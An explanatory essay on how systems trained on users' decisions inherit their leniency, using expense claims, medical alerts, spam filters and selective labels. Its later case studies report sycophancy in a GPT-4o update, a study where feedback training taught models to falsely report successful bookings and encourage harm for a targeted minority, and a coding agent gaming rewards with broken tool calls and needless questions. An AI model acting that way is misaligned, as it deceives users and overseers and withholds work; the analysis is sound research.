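Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses*, had a physician, a pharmacist and a nurse review 382 medication alerts from the emergency department of a hospital in Seoul. Doctors had overridden 92.9% of the alerts, but 92.4% of their responses were appropriate, because only 28 alerts (7.3%) were relevant to the patient's condition. The software applied fixed rules and took little account of the individual patient.

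The doctors responded appropriately more than nine times out of ten overall, but to only 13 of the 28 relevant alerts. That is a small number of cases, and the researchers chose the sample from 20 alerts that doctors often overrode, so the results don't describe every alert in the hospital.

Suppose the hospital had trained software to suppress useless alerts, assuming that doctors override bad alerts and accept good ones. The log listed 200 of the 382 alerts as overridden and 182 as not overridden. The reviewers found 14 relevant alerts in each group (7% and 7.7%), so the recorded overrides would have given the developer almost no help in telling good alerts from bad ones.

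The log was wrong partly because it counted an alert as accepted if the doctor withdrew the prescription, even if the doctor then ordered the same thing again. Park and colleagues counted an identical order for the same patient within 48 hours as an override. They found 355 overrides, while the log had 200. So at least 155 of the 182 alerts logged as accepted had not changed the treatment. An earlier study at the hospital, which used only the log, had reported an override rate of 61.9%. The mislabelled entries explain some of the gap between the two studies, but the later study also concentrated on frequently overridden alerts, and the hospital had changed the database behind its alerts.

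The reviewers' judgements were not very reliable. Their agreement, measured by kappa (0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.47 on whether an alert was relevant and 0.28 on whether the doctor's response was appropriate. Kappa can be low because nearly all the cases have the same answer, as they did here. But the reviewers also had to infer the doctors' reasons, because the software hadn't asked for them. They settled disagreements by discussion. Random mistakes about relevance could have hidden a real difference between the two groups of alerts, so "almost no information" is a safer reading than "none".

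Expense software can produce the same kind of error. If Tom rejects Maya's dinner claim but approves it when she resubmits it unchanged, a developer who keeps only his first action will record the claim as rejected even though the company paid it. Linking resubmissions to the original claim would fix this.

Other decisions never reach the log. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt. Separately, 62% of users had bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a large class of commands. The 97% approval rate covers only the prompts that people still saw. Similarly, if a company automatically pays claims under $25, a developer shouldn't count those payments as managers' approvals.

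### Asking a second person

In blind repetition, a second person decides the same case from the same information without seeing the first person's answer. The second person can be another manager, so the developer doesn't need a panel of experts, but the method doubles the work on every case it covers.

Hiding the first answer from a second reviewer seems to affect how often they disagree. In the English breast-screening programme, two people read each woman's X-rays and decide whether to recall her for more tests. Some centres hide the first reader's decision from the second. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) compared centres that did and didn't hide it, using records for 1,119,191 women. When the first reader recalled a woman, the second disagreed 38.6% of the time if the decision was hidden and 33.0% if it was visible. When the first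 reader hadn't recalled her, hiding the decision made almost no difference.

The study was observational, and the centres may have differed in other ways. For example, first readers also recalled slightly fewer women at centres where the second reader couldn't see their decision, although what the second reader saw could not have affected them. But the result is what one would expect if people tend to go along with an answer they have already seen. Scurich and Albright argue that forensic laboratories should abandon checks in which the second examiner knows the first one's conclusion, because such checks tend to reinforce errors.

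Disagreements set a minimum for the error rate. If two managers disagree on 10% of claims, and every claim has one correct answer, at least one of them is wrong on each of those claims. Their average error rate is therefore at least 5%. It could be much higher, because they may also agree on wrong answers.

A second person checking a decision independently would miss some of the first person's mistakes. *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* estimates that when one examiner wrongly rules out a match, a second would make the same mistake about 19% of the time. When the original examiners repeated the comparisons months later, they avoided 69.9% of their earlier mistakes of this kind, which means many of the errors weren't habitual. A second examiner also helps because some examiners make far more of these mistakes than others, and a randomly chosen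 colleague will probably make fewer than they do.

Managers who approve small overspends may have more in common. In the earlier example, they approved 18 of 20 dinners slightly over the limit. If another manager from the same company has the same 90% chance of approving each one, that manager will confirm about nine out of ten wrong approvals in a blind repeat. Tom and the second manager might agree because they both know the policy well, or because neither would bother a colleague over $40.

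A disagreement also doesn't show who made the mistake. The second manager may refuse Maya's dinner only because he doesn't know about the other client, so someone still has to ask Tom.

### Choosing a method and using the result

If bad cases are very rare, planting is usually the practical choice. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a random sample of 300 prompts has about a three in four chance of containing no dangerous commands, so reviewers could spend days on it and learn nothing about how users handle such commands. Dinners over the limit are probably common enough for reviewers to check a random sample, and the receipt and the policy are already on file. Blind repetition is a reasonable first step if the developer has no expert reviewers and mainly wants to know whether managers apply the same standard.

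The methods can also be combined. Two managers can decide a sample of claims separately, and reviewers can check all the disagreements and a random selection of the agreements. Including the agreements adds work, but without them the reviewers would miss the mistakes that both managers made.

Whichever method a developer uses, the result applies only to the kind of case tested, since managers can be strict about large overspends and lenient about small ones. A low error rate also doesn't mean that the log will make good labels. To check this, the developer can use the reviewed sample to compare the share of bad cases among those that users approved and those that they refused. At the Seoul hospital, the equivalent shares were 7% and 7.7%, so collecting a larger log would have been pointless even though the doctors were mostly right. In the example of 1,000 expense claims, about 6% of the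 approved claims were bad, compared with 80% of the refused ones. Those managers approved most of the claims they should have refused, but their refusals were usually right.

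## How lenient labels make a lenient system

Suppose a company receives 1,000 expense claims, of which 900 follow its policy and 100 break it. Managers wrongly refuse 2% of the good claims (18) and wrongly approve a share r of the bad ones. This example is invented, like the earlier one with 1,000 claims, but here r can vary, so we can work out how lenient managers have to be before they mislead a developer who treats their decisions as correct.

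### Choosing between systems

A perfect system approves the 900 good claims and refuses the 100 bad ones. If managers approve 40% of the bad claims (r = 40%), it matches their decisions on the 882 good claims they approved and the 60 bad claims they refused, or 942 in all. A program that approves everything matches their decisions on the same 882 good claims and the 40 bad claims they approved, or 922. If r is 60%, the program that approves everything matches 942 decisions and the perfect system matches 922.

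As in the earlier example, a system that approves everything scores better than one that judges every claim correctly once managers approve more than half of the bad claims. The 2% makes no difference because both systems approve every good claim.

Real candidates usually fall between these extremes, and the worse one can then have the higher agreement rate even when r is below one half. At r = 40%, a system has a 60% chance of matching the manager if it refuses a bad claim and a 40% chance if it approves it, so catching a bad claim adds only 0.2 to the expected number of agreements. Wrongly refusing a good claim subtracts 0.96, because managers approve 98% of good claims and refuse 2%. A developer who picks the system with the highest agreement rate is treating one false refusal as about as bad as five false approvals, whether or not the company agrees.

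Here are two invented prompts, scored at r = 40%. The agreement figures assume that the system's mistakes are unrelated to the managers' mistakes.

| | Strict prompt | Lenient prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Bad claims refused, out of 100 | 90 | 40 |
| Good claims refused, out of 900 | 12 | 0 |
| Correct decisions, out of 1,000 | 978 | 940 |
| Expected agreement with managers | 928 | 930 |

The strict prompt makes 38 more correct decisions than the lenient prompt but still agrees with the managers less often. The gap would be much larger if the lenient prompt tended to approve the same bad claims as the managers. If the 60 bad claims that the lenient prompt approves included all 40 that the managers approve, it would agree with them on 962 claims.

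*All models are wrong, some are useful* (2024) tests how much accuracy a developer can lose by using noisy labels to choose a model. Across 18 collections of models for image and text tasks, the chosen model was always less accurate than the best one available. The gap was usually a few percentage points, but it ranged from 0.96 to 15.93. The loss can therefore be serious, but none of the tasks involved lenient users, so the results don't show how large it would be for expense claims.

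Developers can avoid the reversal by scoring systems on *balanced error*, which is the average of two shares from the log: the recorded approvals that the system refuses and the recorded refusals that it approves. Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, prove that balanced error ranks systems in the same order on labels with errors as on correct labels, provided that the error rates are constant and not too high. At r = 60%, the perfect system refuses 60 of the 942 recorded approvals (6%) and approves 18 of the 58 recorded refusals (31%), so its balanced error is about 19%. The program that approves everything scores 0% and 100%, so its balanced error is 50%. The developer can see which is better without knowing r. But balanced error gives a mistake on a rare bad claim much more weight than a mistake on a good one,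 and the company may not want that.

### Learning from the log

The developer can also train a model on the managers' decisions. Let p be the true chance that a claim is in policy, given all the information the model receives about it. For an ordinary train fare with a clear receipt, p might be 0.99. For a large dinner bill that doesn't show how many people ate, it might be 0.3.

The log doesn't contain p, so the model learns the chance that a manager approved the claim. That can happen because the claim is in policy and the manager correctly approves it, which has probability 0.98 × p. Or the claim breaks the policy and the manager approves it anyway, which has probability r × (1 − p). Adding these together gives

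r + (1 − 0.02 − r) × p

If the model approves whenever this chance exceeds one half, it approves when

p > (0.5 − r) / (0.98 − r)

At r = 40%, the right-hand side is 0.1 / 0.58, or about 0.17. The model therefore approves claims with as little as a 17% chance of being in policy, while a model trained on correct labels would approve only those above 50%. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, prove the same result for any pair of constant error rates that add up to less than 100%.

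Suppose a model can't tell 100 dinners apart, and p, the probability that a dinner is in policy, is 0.3 for each. Thirty are in policy, and managers approve about 29 of those. The other 70 break the policy, and managers approve 28. The log therefore contains about 57 approvals and 43 refusals. The model approves all 100 dinners because approval is the more common decision. It wrongly approves 70, compared with the managers' 28. A system trained on the decisions of lenient users can therefore be more lenient than those users.

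The cut-off falls slowly at first, to 0.45 when r is 10%, 0.38 at 20% and 0.29 at 30%. At 50% it reaches zero, and the model approves everything.

However, a lower cut-off only matters for claims that the model can't classify with certainty. If every receipt were complete and every rule clear, p would be 0 or 1 for each claim, and a cut-off of 0.17 would produce the same decisions as a cut-off of 0.5. Even managers who approved 40% of bad claims would then do no harm, as long as the developer had enough data. Asking employees to list their dinner guests might therefore reduce leniency as much as better labels would.

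The model can also still rank claims correctly. Menon and colleagues show that the chance of a recorded approval rises with p when error rates are constant. At r = 60%, it rises from 60% for a claim that certainly violates policy to 98% for one that certainly complies. A developer who knew r could keep the model and move the cut-off.

But the developer usually can't work out where to put it from the log alone. *Bayes classifier cannot be learned from noisy responses with unknown noise rates* (2023) shows that the best decision rule can be learned without knowing the error rates only when there are two possible answers and both are equally common. Expense claims don't meet that condition, because most of them are good. Menon and colleagues estimate error rates from the log, but they need extra assumptions. Roughly, if some claims are certain violations, managers will approve those at the rate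 r, so r is the lowest approval rate in the data. The developer has to assume that such claims exist and that managers approve them as often as any other violation.

Methods that work in experiments may also have been tested on an easier problem than they would face in practice. *Learning a calibrated decision head from logged bandit feedback* (2026) uses simulated feedback, in which any errors occur at a known rate and are equally likely in both directions. The paper lists this as a limitation because real feedback arrives late, is biased towards some errors and has an unknown error rate.

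### Small overspends and favoured colleagues

So far, r has been the same for every bad claim. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) studies the harder problem in which the error rate varies from case to case, as when managers approve small overspends more often than large ones.

Suppose that 50 of the 100 bad claims are slightly over a limit and 50 are far over it. Managers approve 35 of the small overspends and 5 of the large ones, so r is still 40% overall. The perfect system still matches their decisions on 942 claims. A system that approves small overspends and refuses large ones matches them on 962: 882 good claims, 35 small overspends and 45 large ones. It scores higher than the perfect system, even though r is below one half overall, because r is 70% for small overspends and the system can identify them.

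Training has the same effect. Managers approve 70% of even the most obvious small overspends, so a model that can identify these claims will approve all of them. For large overspends, r is 10% and the cut-off is 0.45, which is nearly right.

Now suppose the two groups are senior and junior staff instead, with the same approval rates. If the model can see job titles, it will approve every claim from senior staff. If it can't, and nothing else on the claim reveals seniority, it will use a cut-off of 0.17 for everyone. Both results are bad, but seeing job titles lets the model copy the managers' favouritism. Because labels can be biased, *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* challenges the widely held view that giving a model more data can't make its predictions worse. Removing job titles might not be enough to prevent the favouritism, since a department name or an expensive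 hotel can also suggest that someone is senior.

Favouritism also puts claims in the wrong order. A senior employee's claim with a 10% chance of being in policy has about a 73% chance of a recorded approval, while a junior employee's claim with a 60% chance of being in policy has only a 63% chance. Any single cut-off that approves the junior employee's claim will also approve the senior employee's.

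### Leniency without retraining

Choosing prompts by agreement rate can make a system lenient even if the developer never retrains the LLM, as the two prompts above show. If the developer tests a new prompt every month and keeps whichever has the higher agreement rate, several small changes can add up to a much more lenient system.

Reading individual disagreements can mislead the developer too. At r = 40%, a perfect system disagrees with managers on 58 claims, and in 40 of them it refuses a claim the manager approved. All 58 are managers' mistakes. A developer who assumes they are the system's mistakes will conclude that it errs mostly by being too strict, and may add an instruction such as "allow modest overspends".

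Examples in the prompt have a similar effect. Developers often give an LLM a few past cases with their answers as a pattern to follow. If a developer takes ten over-limit dinners from the log at r = 40%, about four will show an approval. If they are all small overspends like those above, about seven will. The prompt then contains a written limit of $75 and several examples of approved dinners that exceeded it.

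The policy text can change as well. Ramp built an editor so that customers who disagree with its agent's output or reasoning can change the policy the agent reads. According to Accounting Today, the agents can also suggest policy edits after observing how staff use the system. If managers keep approving dinners at $95 a head and someone raises the limit to $95, the agent will start approving them too.

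Ramp presents these edits as a way to make policies more accurate, and they often will. It argues that a passage that confuses an LLM would probably confuse a person too. If the people responsible for the budget want a $95 limit, dinners at $95 are no longer violations. But if someone raised the limit just to stop the agent from contradicting managers, the policy now includes the managers' leniency. Reviewers who label claims against the current text won't notice, because the claims now comply with it.

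### When the system's own approvals enter the log

Suppose the company lets a model approve claims by itself and send the rest to managers. The model approves 30 of the 100 bad claims, and the software logs them as approvals. Managers approve 40% of the other 70, or 28. The log now contains 58 approvals of bad claims, so the recorded r has risen from 40% to 58%, although the managers are no more lenient than before.

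In this log, even a claim that is certainly a violation has a 58% chance of being recorded as approved. In this simple setting, where r is the same for all bad claims and the model approves any claim whose predicted chance of approval is above one half, a model trained on this log approves every claim, so managers see none. The next log then contains 1,000 approvals, all of which match the system's decisions.

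The first model didn't need to approve as many as 30. If it approves a share a of the bad claims and managers approve 40% of the rest, the recorded r is

a + (1 − a) × 0.4

This exceeds one half once the first model approves at least 17 of the 100 bad claims (a > 1/6). If managers wrongly approved only 10% of the bad claims they saw, the first model would have to approve 45 for this to happen.

The developer can break this loop by recording who made each decision and leaving out the automatic ones. Managers approved 28 of the 70 bad claims they saw, so the recorded r stays at 40%. In practice, though, the claims that reach managers may be the hard ones, and managers may follow the system's recommendation.

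Experiments with image classifiers show a milder version of the loop. In *Data Feedback Loops* (2022), models labelled new pictures and then learned from a mixture of those labels and others. Over 90 rounds, the training set grew from 50,000 pictures to 500,000. The models increasingly over-predicted "dog", and the bias grew faster when they had labelled 80% of the new pictures than when they had labelled 50%. Because the models had more data, overall accuracy still rose, by 1.6% in the 80% case and 2.4% in the 50% case, so a developer watching only accuracy would have missed the bias. The bias was fairly stable, without the runaway growth of the expense example, where a small change in r can take the model past one half.

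Employees may also change what they submit. If they learn that nobody refuses a $95 dinner, more of them will probably order one, and the company will have more than 100 bad claims. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) studies systems that change people's behaviour in this way and are then retrained on the results. Retraining would repeat old mistakes even if behaviour stayed the same. When people react to those mistakes, they also submit new claims that the system can get wrong.

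### Outcomes that nobody observes

A developer who tries to avoid these problems by using later outcomes as labels, instead of users' decisions, may have outcomes for only some cases. A bank can label a loan by whether the borrower repaid, but it never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

Researchers call this the *selective labels problem*. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) illustrates it with bail decisions. We can find out whether a defendant returns to court only if the judge releases them. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg et al., 2018) faces the same problem in comparing an algorithm's predictions with judges' decisions. When the algorithm recommends releasing someone whom the judge jailed, the data can't show whether that would have been a mistake. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour,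 2025) points out that the data for evaluating a new system come from the decision process that the system is supposed to improve.

Auditing only approved claims can make a system lenient even when its users are strict. Suppose managers refuse 95 of 100 minibar claims and approve the other five because the employees explained by email that the hotel had no safe drinking water. The company later audits only the claims it paid, and all five pass. Every minibar claim in the audit results is therefore labeled good, so a model trained on those results approves minibar claims. Its training data leaves out the 95 refusals and the emails, so nothing in it shows that the five claims were unusual.

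*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) considers decision-makers who, like these managers, have information the algorithm lacks. For some measures of error, the data then give only a range of possible values. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that standard corrections for unrepresentative samples often fail even when all the relevant information is on record. If experts always refuse a certain type of case, for example, there are no outcomes of that type to give extra weight to.

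Selective labels can also make a system too strict. Valdrighi and colleagues prove this with a small example in which every applicant would repay, so the best model with full information would accept everyone. The current model accepts only one group, which is 10% of the population. Retraining on the accepted applicants makes the model favour that group as strongly as its settings allow. It keeps rejecting the other 90%, so the training data never include the repayments that would correct it.

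Lakkaraju and colleagues partly solved the problem by using differences in leniency between judges. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a stricter one releases 80 of a similar 100. The researchers know what happened to all 90, so they can use the algorithm to choose ten of them to jail. They then compare how many of the remaining 80 failed to return to court with how many of the stricter judge's 80 did. This method requires the judges to have similar cases, and it can't test an algorithm that releases more people than the most lenient judge does.

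A decision-maker can also accept some doubtful cases to find out what happens. *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels* works out how to balance the losses from these experiments against their later benefits. In its simplest version, the best policy starts relatively lenient and becomes stricter as outcomes accumulate. This deliberate leniency helps only if someone records the outcomes.

Refusals of expense claims are easier to check than refusals of loans or bail, because a reviewer can compare the claim with the receipt and the policy and usually find out whether the refusal was right. A reviewer cannot tell from a refused loan application whether the applicant would have repaid.

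### When the drift does not occur

Lenient labels do little damage if r is small. At r = 5%, the perfect system agrees with managers on 977 claims, the program that approves everything agrees with them on 887, and the cut-off for a trained model is 0.48. But r can be low on average even if managers nearly always approve one group of claims, so it has to be small for each type of claim that the system can recognise.

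A developer can also require more certainty before the system approves anything by itself. If the model approves only when the chance of a recorded approval is above 90%, and refers everything else to a person, then at r = 40% it approves claims with p above 0.86. With perfect labels the cutoff would be 0.90, so the managers' leniency has little effect. This protection weakens if the developer lowers the 90% requirement to improve the agreement rate.

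Independent audits help in a different way, by giving developers correct labels to test a model against. Suppose the company checks a random 10% of claims after the model has pushed the recorded r up to 58%. Correcting those labels would reduce r only to about 52%, which is above one half, so a model trained on the corrected log would still approve everything. But the audit would contain about ten bad claims, and the auditors would find that the log recorded about six of them as approvals. A developer who scored the next model against the auditors' answers would see that approving everything was wrong, even though the log still contained many mistakes.

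A company sometimes learns of a mistake without an audit, because a borrower stops paying or a client mentions that he wasn't at the dinner. If the company learned about half of the 40 bad claims that managers approved, and the developer corrected those labels, r would fall from 40% to 20% and the cut-off would rise from 0.17 to 0.38. The corrections have to arrive before the developer trains the next model, and a loan can take years to go bad. They also have to cover the common mistakes. A company will probably hear about a forged hotel bill eventually, but it may never hear about a dinner that was $40 over the limit.

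## What happened when systems were trained on user feedback

In theory, a system trained on lenient users' decisions will become lenient too. Engineers have published what went wrong with several systems trained on user feedback. ChatGPT became too agreeable, roughly as predicted, but the people who labelled email for the best-known spam experiments erred mostly towards strictness, and a coding agent became too cautious to do its job.

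### Spam filters

When a spam filter lets spam into the inbox, it makes a false approval. In the 2000s, researchers tested filters by giving them the correct label after each message. The best filters misclassified less than 0.5% of messages.

In *Filtering Email Spam in the Presence of Noisy User Feedback*, Sculley and Cormack (2008) tested how spam filters perform when users mislabel some of their email. They found that these errors could "harm or even break" the best filters, including recent winners of TREC, the main research competition. Modifying the filters to cope with wrong labels worked when the errors were random, but mistakes made by real people remained a problem.

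These people were labelling other people's mail on SpamOrHam, a website that showed visitors emails from Enron, the collapsed energy company. Each visitor saw a picture of a randomly chosen email, along with its raw text, and clicked "This is Spam", "This is Ham" (wanted mail) or "I'm not sure" (Virus Bulletin, 2006). About 6.7% of the labels were wrong, judged against a gold standard that the competition's organisers had prepared more carefully.

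Visitors were more likely to call a wanted message spam than to call a spam message wanted. *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth* (Cormack and Kołcz, 2009) gives counts for 80,476 of the messages. Visitors called 3,596 of the 34,208 wanted messages spam (10.5%) and 1,939 of the 46,268 spam messages wanted (4.2%). One likely reason is that visitors had nothing to lose by marking a stranger's newsletter as spam, and no way of knowing whether the stranger had signed up for it. The organisers may also have defined spam more narrowly than the visitors did.

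A real mail program could easily produce the opposite bias. If its developer assumes that any unreported message is wanted, the program will label spam as wanted when a user deletes it without reporting it. Cormack and Kołcz suggest that labels collected this way may contain even more errors than the visitors' labels.

#### How much damage the wrong labels did

The damage depended heavily on the filter. Cormack and Kołcz trained filters on the visitors' labels and scored them against the gold standard. They tested some filters both with their usual settings and with settings that gave each label less influence.

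| Filter | Error with usual settings | Error with adjusted settings |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 5.99% | 1.82% |
| Logistic regression | 4.27% | 2.13% |

Both methods learn how strongly each snippet of text suggests spam. With its usual settings, the support vector machine put heavy weight on fitting every label, including the wrong ones, and had nearly the same error rate as the visitors. After the adjustment, it made far fewer mistakes than the people who had labelled its training data.

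Cormack worked on both papers, and the second disputes part of the first. Cormack and Kołcz question whether people's mistakes harm filters more than random mistakes do, because some of the apparent filter errors were errors in the gold standard. When they combined the filters' outputs into a new answer key, the adjusted support vector machine's error fell from 1.82% to 0.85%. They acknowledge that an answer key built from filters may repeat the filters' mistakes. They conclude that noise-tolerant filters do slightly worse with noisy labels than the best filters do with clean ones, but much better than the earlier results suggested.

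Simpler filters also coped better with labeling errors. Sculley and Cormack (2009), in *Going Mini*, trained filters on human labels for three email collections, in which 4%, 5% and 16% of the labels were wrong, and tested them on gold labels. Some of these filters used no more than 64 snippets of text, where a standard filter might use millions. On two of the three collections, several of the small filters beat a support vector machine that used every snippet. The paper's explanation is that a simple model has less capacity to fit individual mistakes.

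Using a simple model helps less with consistent mistakes, such as managers' leniency about small overspends, because even a simple model can learn them. Kolcz and Cormack found that errors in spam labels also depend substantially on the content of the message.

#### Learning from a lenient teacher

In *Autonomous Personal Filtering Improves Global Spam Filter Performance*, Cormack and Mojdeh tested whether a model copies the errors in its labels. They replaced the user with a commercial spam filter and trained new filters on its verdicts. The commercial filter was lenient, letting through 6.64% of spam and blocking 0.63% of wanted mail. For a fair comparison, they set each new filter to block the same 0.63% of wanted mail.

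A naive Bayes filter, which counts how often each snippet appears in spam and in wanted mail, then let through 0.29% of spam. Logistic regression let through 5.98%, almost as much as the teacher. Both learned from the same labels, but Cormack and Mojdeh conclude that logistic regression learned the pattern in the teacher's mistakes, which were closer to random noise for naive Bayes.

Results were worse when filters learned from SpamAssassin, a widely used filter that relies partly on patterns in the text. In another collection of email, SpamAssassin let through 16.70% of spam. All three filters trained only on its verdicts let through more, from 18.86% for naive Bayes to 31.36% for logistic regression, while blocking the same share of wanted mail. A learning filter can reproduce text patterns more easily than, say, a private list of known spammers.

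Feedback from a real user worked very well in the same study. While reading email as usual, the recipient of 266,424 messages labelled 3,843 of them, mostly ones the filter was unsure about. The resulting filter let through 0.04% of the spam, compared with 0.81% for a commercial webmail service that blocked the same share of wanted mail. The result comes from one person's inbox, but unlike the SpamOrHam visitors, the recipient knew which messages were wanted and would be affected by the filter's mistakes.

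#### Feedback from people who want the filter to fail

Some users have a reason to label spam as legitimate. Virus Bulletin's *Microsoft sues alleged spammer for gaming Hotmail's spam filter* (2010) describes a campaign whose defender argued that the messages weren't spam because many users had moved them from their junk folders to their inboxes. The sender was believed to have created those accounts to do this. If so, each moved message gave Hotmail a false "not spam" label. This was an allegation in a lawsuit, and it concerns deliberate fraud, which is a different problem from feedback skewed because managers are busy or kind.

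### Ratings from the person who wants a yes

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it agreed with users or flattered them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

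OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals include whether a response is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users.

The update combined this signal with changes to memory, fresher data and other changes. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each "may have played a part" in the problem. It believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It says user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses", so the ratings "likely" amplified the shift. OpenAI doesn't report training the same update with and without the ratings, a comparison that could have shown how much they mattered.

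Before the launch, OpenAI ran an A/B test, in which it gave the new model to a small number of users and compared the results with those of the existing model. It judges such tests by thumbs ratings, users' preferences between responses and how much people use the product. The users seemed to like the new model, and the test did not catch the problem. It was a poor check on the new reward because a model that had learned to please people would be expected to do well on a test of whether people were pleased.

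OpenAI's other automated tests also generally looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases specifically measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they didn't identify sycophancy as the problem, and some were more worried about tone and style. OpenAI gave more weight to the good numbers from users than to the experts' vague doubts, which it now says was the wrong call.

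After the release, OpenAI spent two days monitoring how people used the model, and by Sunday it had decided that the behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, 28 April. It promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when A/B test results look good, but it didn't promise to stop using thumbs ratings as a reward.

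ChatGPT users rate the answers to their own questions, whereas Ramp's managers decide on other people's expenses. The equivalent at Ramp would be asking Maya to rate the decision on her own dinner. Tom may be reluctant to refuse her, but he can at least see a reason to. If an expense agent learned from the ratings of the employees who submit claims, the pressure towards approval would probably be much stronger than if it learned from managers' decisions.

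#### Simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues had produced a more extreme version of this behaviour in simulations the year before, reported in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training. Other LLMs played the users and rated its responses. The researchers marked the conversations with especially high or low ratings as thumbs up or thumbs down, trained the model on them, and repeated the process with the new version.

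In one set-up, a user asks the model to book a ticket, but the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted the error. After training, the model often claimed that the booking had succeeded. At other times it carried on as if it had never tried to book, or questioned whether the trip was a good idea. With a false success message, as with a false approval, the user is happy when rating it and finds out later, if at all.

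In another set-up, users told the model that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs or steal, and rated it highly if it encouraged them. The model behaved well at the start but learned to encourage them after only a few rounds of training. Williams and colleagues got similar results with several sizes of Gemma 2, another family of models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

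The model learned to encourage harm even when only 2% of the simulated users rewarded it and the rest rewarded sensible advice. It learned to tell the two groups apart from their descriptions, and encouraged harm only among the 2%. This scored better than treating everyone the same way because it pleased both groups.

An expense agent that knows which manager will review a claim could similarly learn to be lenient for the few managers who reward leniency and stay strict for everyone else. If those managers handle 2% of claims, a random sample of 500 claims would contain only about ten of theirs, so the agent's overall accuracy would hardly change. In the simulations, standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language showed no difference between the original model and the one that targeted 2% of users.

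Two attempted remedies had mixed results. Mixing examples of safe behaviour into the training data improved the model's scores on standard tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when the examples made up as much as 75% of the data. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before each round of training often helped. In the booking set-up, though, the model stopped lying but became more likely to talk users out of booking, because GPT-4o-mini was worse at identifying this as harmful.

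All of these ratings came from simulated users whose instructions the researchers wrote, and the researchers describe one of their set-ups as unrealistic. They argue that the 2% result makes realism less important, because a small minority of real users who reward bad behaviour could be enough to produce the effect. That depends on the model being able to identify those users. In the main experiment, the descriptions of these users hinted that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but a further test found that the effect occurred without this hint.

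Williams and colleagues compared the same model before and after training, so they have much better evidence than OpenAI that feedback caused the change. OpenAI's case shows that a large company's checks can fail to catch a sycophantic model before it reaches real users. Neither source shows how often a product trained on ordinary ratings will go wrong.

### A coding agent that avoided risky work

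*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor, a programming software company, trains its coding agent, Composer, on the behaviour of real users. Cursor releases a version of the model, records how users respond, converts those responses into rewards and updates the model. It then tests the new version and, if nothing has got much worse, releases it. A full cycle takes about five hours.

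Speed matters because the feedback applies to a particular version of the model. If Cursor waited a month, it would be training its current model on reactions to an older model's mistakes. Cursor also prefers real users to simulated ones because it finds a programmer much harder to simulate than a computer.

Training on user feedback seems to have improved Cursor's coding agent. In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and responses arrived 10.3% faster. Cursor doesn't give the size of the tests or the uncertainty in these figures. The first two measures also depend on users' reactions, and a programmer may keep an edit because it is correct or because they haven't yet noticed a bug in it.

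#### Broken tool calls

Cursor's Composer model often has to call a tool, for example to read a file or run a command. Cursor at first discarded any training example with an invalid call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because it then never received a negative reward.

This can happen without anyone teaching the model to cheat. If honest attempts at a hard task usually fail, training makes each kind of honest attempt less likely. Broken calls aren't in the data, so training doesn't penalize them, and they make up a growing share of what the model does. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

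A developer who trains an expense agent could make the same mistake by deleting every case that ended in an error or a timeout. Those cases may be the difficult ones, and the agent could then avoid being marked wrong by causing an error or running out of time.

#### Needless questions

The second fault was that Composer's reward depended partly on the edits it made but included no penalty for code it hadn't written, so it learned to ask the user a clarifying question when an edit was risky. Cursor wants Composer to ask questions when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never gave it a reason to stop asking and start editing. The share of responses containing edits would have fallen steeply if nobody had intervened.

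In a simplified version, suppose an edit earns 1 point if the user keeps it and loses 1 point if they reject it, while a question scores 0. If an edit has a 30% chance of being kept, its expected score is 0.3 − 0.7, or −0.4, so the model does better by asking a question, even if the request is clear. Attempting an edit scores better on average only when the chance of it being kept is above 50%.

Jackson and colleagues say they caught this fault through monitoring and changed the reward function, but they don't say how they discovered the broken calls. As in OpenAI's case, we have only the company's account, with no controlled comparison. The explanation is more convincing here, though, because each fault has a specific cause in the reward, and Cursor reports that changing the reward dealt with it.

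#### Do real users prevent cheating?

Cursor argues that cheating is harder to get away with when the users are real. In a simulation, a model that exploits the scoring rule gets a higher score. Real programmers are trying to get something done and complain when the model doesn't help, so each attempt to exploit the reward effectively produces a bug report.

This argument is convincing for faults that annoy users. A programmer who asks for an edit and gets a fourth question will notice. The argument is much weaker when the fault is leniency, because people rarely complain about a wrong approval. OpenAI withdrew its update within days, but the users in its A/B test had liked the model, and some of its own experts had sensed the problem before any user saw it.

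Cursor is also considering versions of Composer that learn from the users of a single organisation, which could help the model learn that organisation's coding habits. An expense agent trained on feedback from one company's managers would also learn their leniency.

### Which answer earns the most

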